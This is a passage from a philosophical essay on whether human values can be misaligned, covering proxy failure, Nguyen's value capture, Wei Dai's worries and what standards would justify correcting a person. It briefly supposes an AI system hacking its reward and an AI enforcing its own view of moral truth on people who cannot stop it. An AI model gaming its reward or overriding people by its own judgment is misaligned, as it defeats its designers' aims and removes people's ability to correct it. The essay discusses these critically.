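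A designer's intent can be the standard for correcting a reward function even if the intent is bad. Suppose a swindler trains an AI system to cheat pensioners by email and rewards it for every reply, and the system learns to collect rewards by replying to its own emails. The system has hacked its reward, so the swindler has a reason to fix the reward function, but everyone else should be glad that the system isn't cheating pensioners.

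In 1960, scientists replaced the metal bar that defined the metre with a definition based on the wavelength of light. The bar had never been the wrong length, since it set the standard, but it wasn't precise enough for their purposes. People also give up aims that serve their other aims badly. A father who notices that his insistence on tidiness is making his children miserable may decide that he cares about it too much. On another day, his wish for some order may stop him from giving in to them. Each aim can check the other without either being more fundamental.

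People usually seem to revise their aims this way, but it works only if some of their values count against others. It wouldn't work for an ideally coherent Caligula, whose values don't. The owner's other values are enough for us to say that his love of tidiness has got out of hand, but to say that human values as a whole are misaligned, we need a standard outside them.

### Hacking our own measures

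People also hack measures that other people have set. The authorities in colonial Hanoi paid rat catchers for each tail they handed in. Rats without tails soon appeared, presumably because the catchers had let them go to breed, and some people set up rat farms (University of Bonn, 2023). The catchers were misaligned with the authorities, but they weren't making a mistake by their own standards, since they wanted money and got it.

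A teacher who "teaches to the test" may be in a different position. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2023) treats this as an example of *proxy failure*, in which a measure stops being a good guide to a goal once people aim at the measure. A teacher who cares only about a bonus for high scores is like the rat catchers. But a teacher who took the job to educate children, and who drills them on old exam papers until they hate reading, has defeated her own aim. (The researchers add that pressure on a measure doesn't always make it useless, and that competitive markets can limit the damage.)

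The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen studies what happens when people come to care about the measure itself. Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026) quotes Nguyen's latest short definition of *value capture*: someone with rich and subtle values meets a simpler version of them, usually a number, and "the simplified version takes over". *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) gives the example of John and Shelley, who wore step-counting Fitbits on a long European holiday. They wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily goal.

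Counting steps isn't always value capture. A man might use a step counter for a few months, ask whether he feels better, and try something else if he doesn't. Nguyen calls this the controlled use of a proxy, because the man still judges the step count by his richer idea of health.

Suppose a woman starts counting her steps to get fit, then hurts her knee. Limping round the park would now add 12,000 steps but make her less fit, while swimming would make her fitter without adding any. If she limps round the park, she is hacking her own reward, because she chose the step count to serve a goal she had before the injury. She is like both the engineer who sets the reward and the robot that pursues it, so reward hacking applies to her even if neither evolution nor a creator counts as her designer.

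The case is harder if she stops caring about fitness and wants only the steps. Nguyen has heard many people say that they put on a Fitbit for their health or happiness and realised years later that they had forgotten that goal. They could recognise the mistake because they still cared about the original goal. But an earlier aim doesn't automatically take priority over a later one. A man who takes up running for his health may come to love running for its own sake, and we wouldn't usually call that reward hacking.

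Nguyen thinks our values should suit our own lives, and that we find out which ones do by trying them. Nguyen takes this from the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who thinks people learn what to value partly by noticing whether their lives are interesting or dull when they live by a value. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, pursuing the obvious goal of harder and harder climbs made Nguyen miserable. Looking for elegant climbs and doing them gracefully worked much better. People can't adjust a Fitbit's goals in this way, because they can't change what it counts.

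The standard here is a form of idealised judgment, roughly what a person would value after living with the alternatives. Someone can adopt a ready-made value and still meet this standard. Nguyen accepts that people whose values have been captured can be energetic and wholehearted, and argues only that values designed for an institution's convenience are less likely to suit a particular person.

The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder found that before *US News & World Report* began ranking American law schools, the schools had different missions, and students often had to think about what they wanted from a legal education. Once the rankings appeared, a school that devoted itself to a poor local community would fall down the list and lose donations. Its administrators might chase a higher rank without changing their values, but many students came to care about rank for its own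 sake. Value capture is therefore broader than reward hacking, because some of these students adopted a ready-made goal before they had formed any aim that it could undermine.

Groups can have the same trouble with measures they design themselves. Nguyen describes, with some details changed, how a university's humanities departments united against budget cuts and agreed to push for 5% more academic posts and a 20% increase in the representation of people of colour. Nguyen would have liked creativity to be a target too, but nobody could think of a way to track it over the years. If the departments filled the new posts with people who bored every student, they would meet their own target for posts but defeat its purpose.

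Institutions leave things out for much the same reason engineers do. People in England once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support a family. The hide was a good measure of what land was worth to the people on it, but only someone who knew the soil and the weather could say how big one was. A distant official could use acres much more easily.

### Can human values fail in new conditions?

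Machine-learning systems often fail in conditions unlike those of their training. Changes to a photograph of a panda that are too small for a person to see can make an image classifier label it a gibbon. In 2018 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, suggested that human values may have similar weaknesses. AI systems might give people power so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up, offer them games they couldn't resist, or produce philosophical arguments that were extremely persuasive but wrong. Dai thinks something like this already happens when ineffective charities appeal to our sense of how much good we are doing.

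The classifier's label is wrong because the picture shows a panda. What corresponds to the panda when a person's values fail? Someone similarly asked Dai how a system of values could be misaligned with itself.

If we treated natural selection as the designer, we could explain why new conditions cause trouble, but we would count the wrong cases as failures. An irresistible game that led its players to neglect their friends and have ten children each would be fine by that standard. A creator's purposes could settle what counts as a failure, if we knew what they were.

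In some of Dai's examples, we can call people misaligned by appealing only to their own values. The donor wanted to help people, and the charity doesn't help them. The player wishes he could stop. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that threatened 600 lives. When they described the option with a certain outcome as saving 200 people, 72% chose it. When they described the same option to another group as letting 400 people die, 22% chose it. Most of these people would presumably agree that the wording shouldn't matter, so at least some of them were making a mistake by their own standards.

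The persuasive argument is a harder case. Like the novel that turns its readers into egoists, it might contain no factual or logical mistakes and leave people glad they came across it. If so, perhaps only an independent moral fact could make their conclusion wrong.

Dai doesn't want to rule out such facts. One could describe the problem as making sure that people's values change only in ways they approve of. Dai compares this to telling mathematicians that their beliefs will change and that they have preferences about how. Many would object that they want their beliefs to be *true*. If ethics is like mathematics, a civilisation that got ethics wrong could waste its whole future, whereas if it isn't, people would at least get a future that suited the values they had by then.

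Dai also suggests that our values make sense only in a small range of situations, and that outside it they produce nearly random answers, which we shouldn't treat as what we really value. This seems right, but a random answer isn't necessarily wrong. If a classifier labels a picture of static an armadillo, it is wrong because there is no armadillo. But if someone asks us whether two people should merge their minds, and nothing in our values or anywhere else settles the question, a confident "yes" isn't mistaken about what is valuable. Merging them would still be rash if they couldn't be separated again.

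Other researchers are more optimistic, because people can reason about unfamiliar situations instead of relying on their first reactions. Dai agrees that reasoning and intuition can check each other, but points out that both can be wrong in the same direction, and cites cults and Nazism as cases where people exploited this.

### What would each reading license?

Suppose an AI system or a government set out to correct Tom, who is thirty-five, has no children and eats meat. He plays a noisy game on his phone until two every morning, although he keeps meaning to stop.

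| Standard for Tom's values | What the corrector might do |
|---|---|
| Fitness | Make him donate sperm |
| A creator's will | Send him to worship, if the creator wants that |
| His own better judgment | Offer to lock the game at midnight |
| Independent moral facts | Stop him eating meat, if eating it is wrong |
| His neighbours' values | Make him turn the sound off |
| None | Leave his values alone |

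Which acts would increase fitness depends on how we measure it. If we measured it by the number of humans, a government could increase it by force. To enlarge its population, Romania banned most abortions in 1966 and made contraceptives hard to get. Births per woman rose from 1.9 to 3.7 within a year, then fell again as women turned to illegal abortions, which killed thousands of them. If we measured fitness by the spread of traits, no policy could increase it for humanity as a whole. Under either measure, falling short of fitness gives Tom no reason to change, so it is hard to see how it could give anyone else a reason to change him.

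A government that knew what God wanted might still have no reason to force people to comply. In *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689), Locke argued that only sincere faith can save a person and that force can't produce it. The argument would not apply if God cared only about outward obedience.

Tom's own better judgment seems a safer standard, and in simple cases it can justify even force. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill imagines a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. The two share the same end, and Isaiah Berlin wrote in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1969) that when people agree about ends, only technical questions about means remain.

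Acting on what people would want if they were wiser is more dangerous. In a passage that the Open University reprints, Berlin warns that someone who claims to know what people's "real" selves want can then "ignore the actual wishes of men or societies", and even torture people on behalf of those selves. A ruler who does this may sincerely believe that his subjects would thank him if they were as wise as he is.

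But even if he is right about what they would value, that doesn't entitle him to make them value it. All four better-informed versions of Ruth wanted her to learn the cello, but all four might be furious if someone forced her to take lessons. People's better judgment covers how others treat them as well as what they pursue. It will often favour information, warnings and choices they can reverse, so an assistant that followed this standard would ask Tom before locking his game. Even less may be necessary when people have adopted a measure for themselves. A step counter, for example, could ask its wearer every few months whether the walking was making her happier.

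Independent moral facts could justify correcting people who would never agree to it, however well informed they were. Dale and Saad think humanity's moral record suggests that aligning AI with human preferences could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one, though they admit it isn't obvious what to align it with instead. An AI system that enforced moral truth would have to rely on its own view of what was true, and if that view was mistaken, the people it corrected might have no way to stop it. The moral facts might also include a right to make some of one's own mistakes, in which case it would be wrong for a system to force Tom to live well.

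If Tom is misaligned only with his neighbours, their dispute can end without anyone's values changing. For example, he could buy headphones. For larger disputes, LaCroix recommends institutions in which people affected by a decision can challenge it.

If there is no standard for human values, nobody can justify changing Tom's values by saying they fail to match one. His neighbours can still complain about his noise because they want to sleep.
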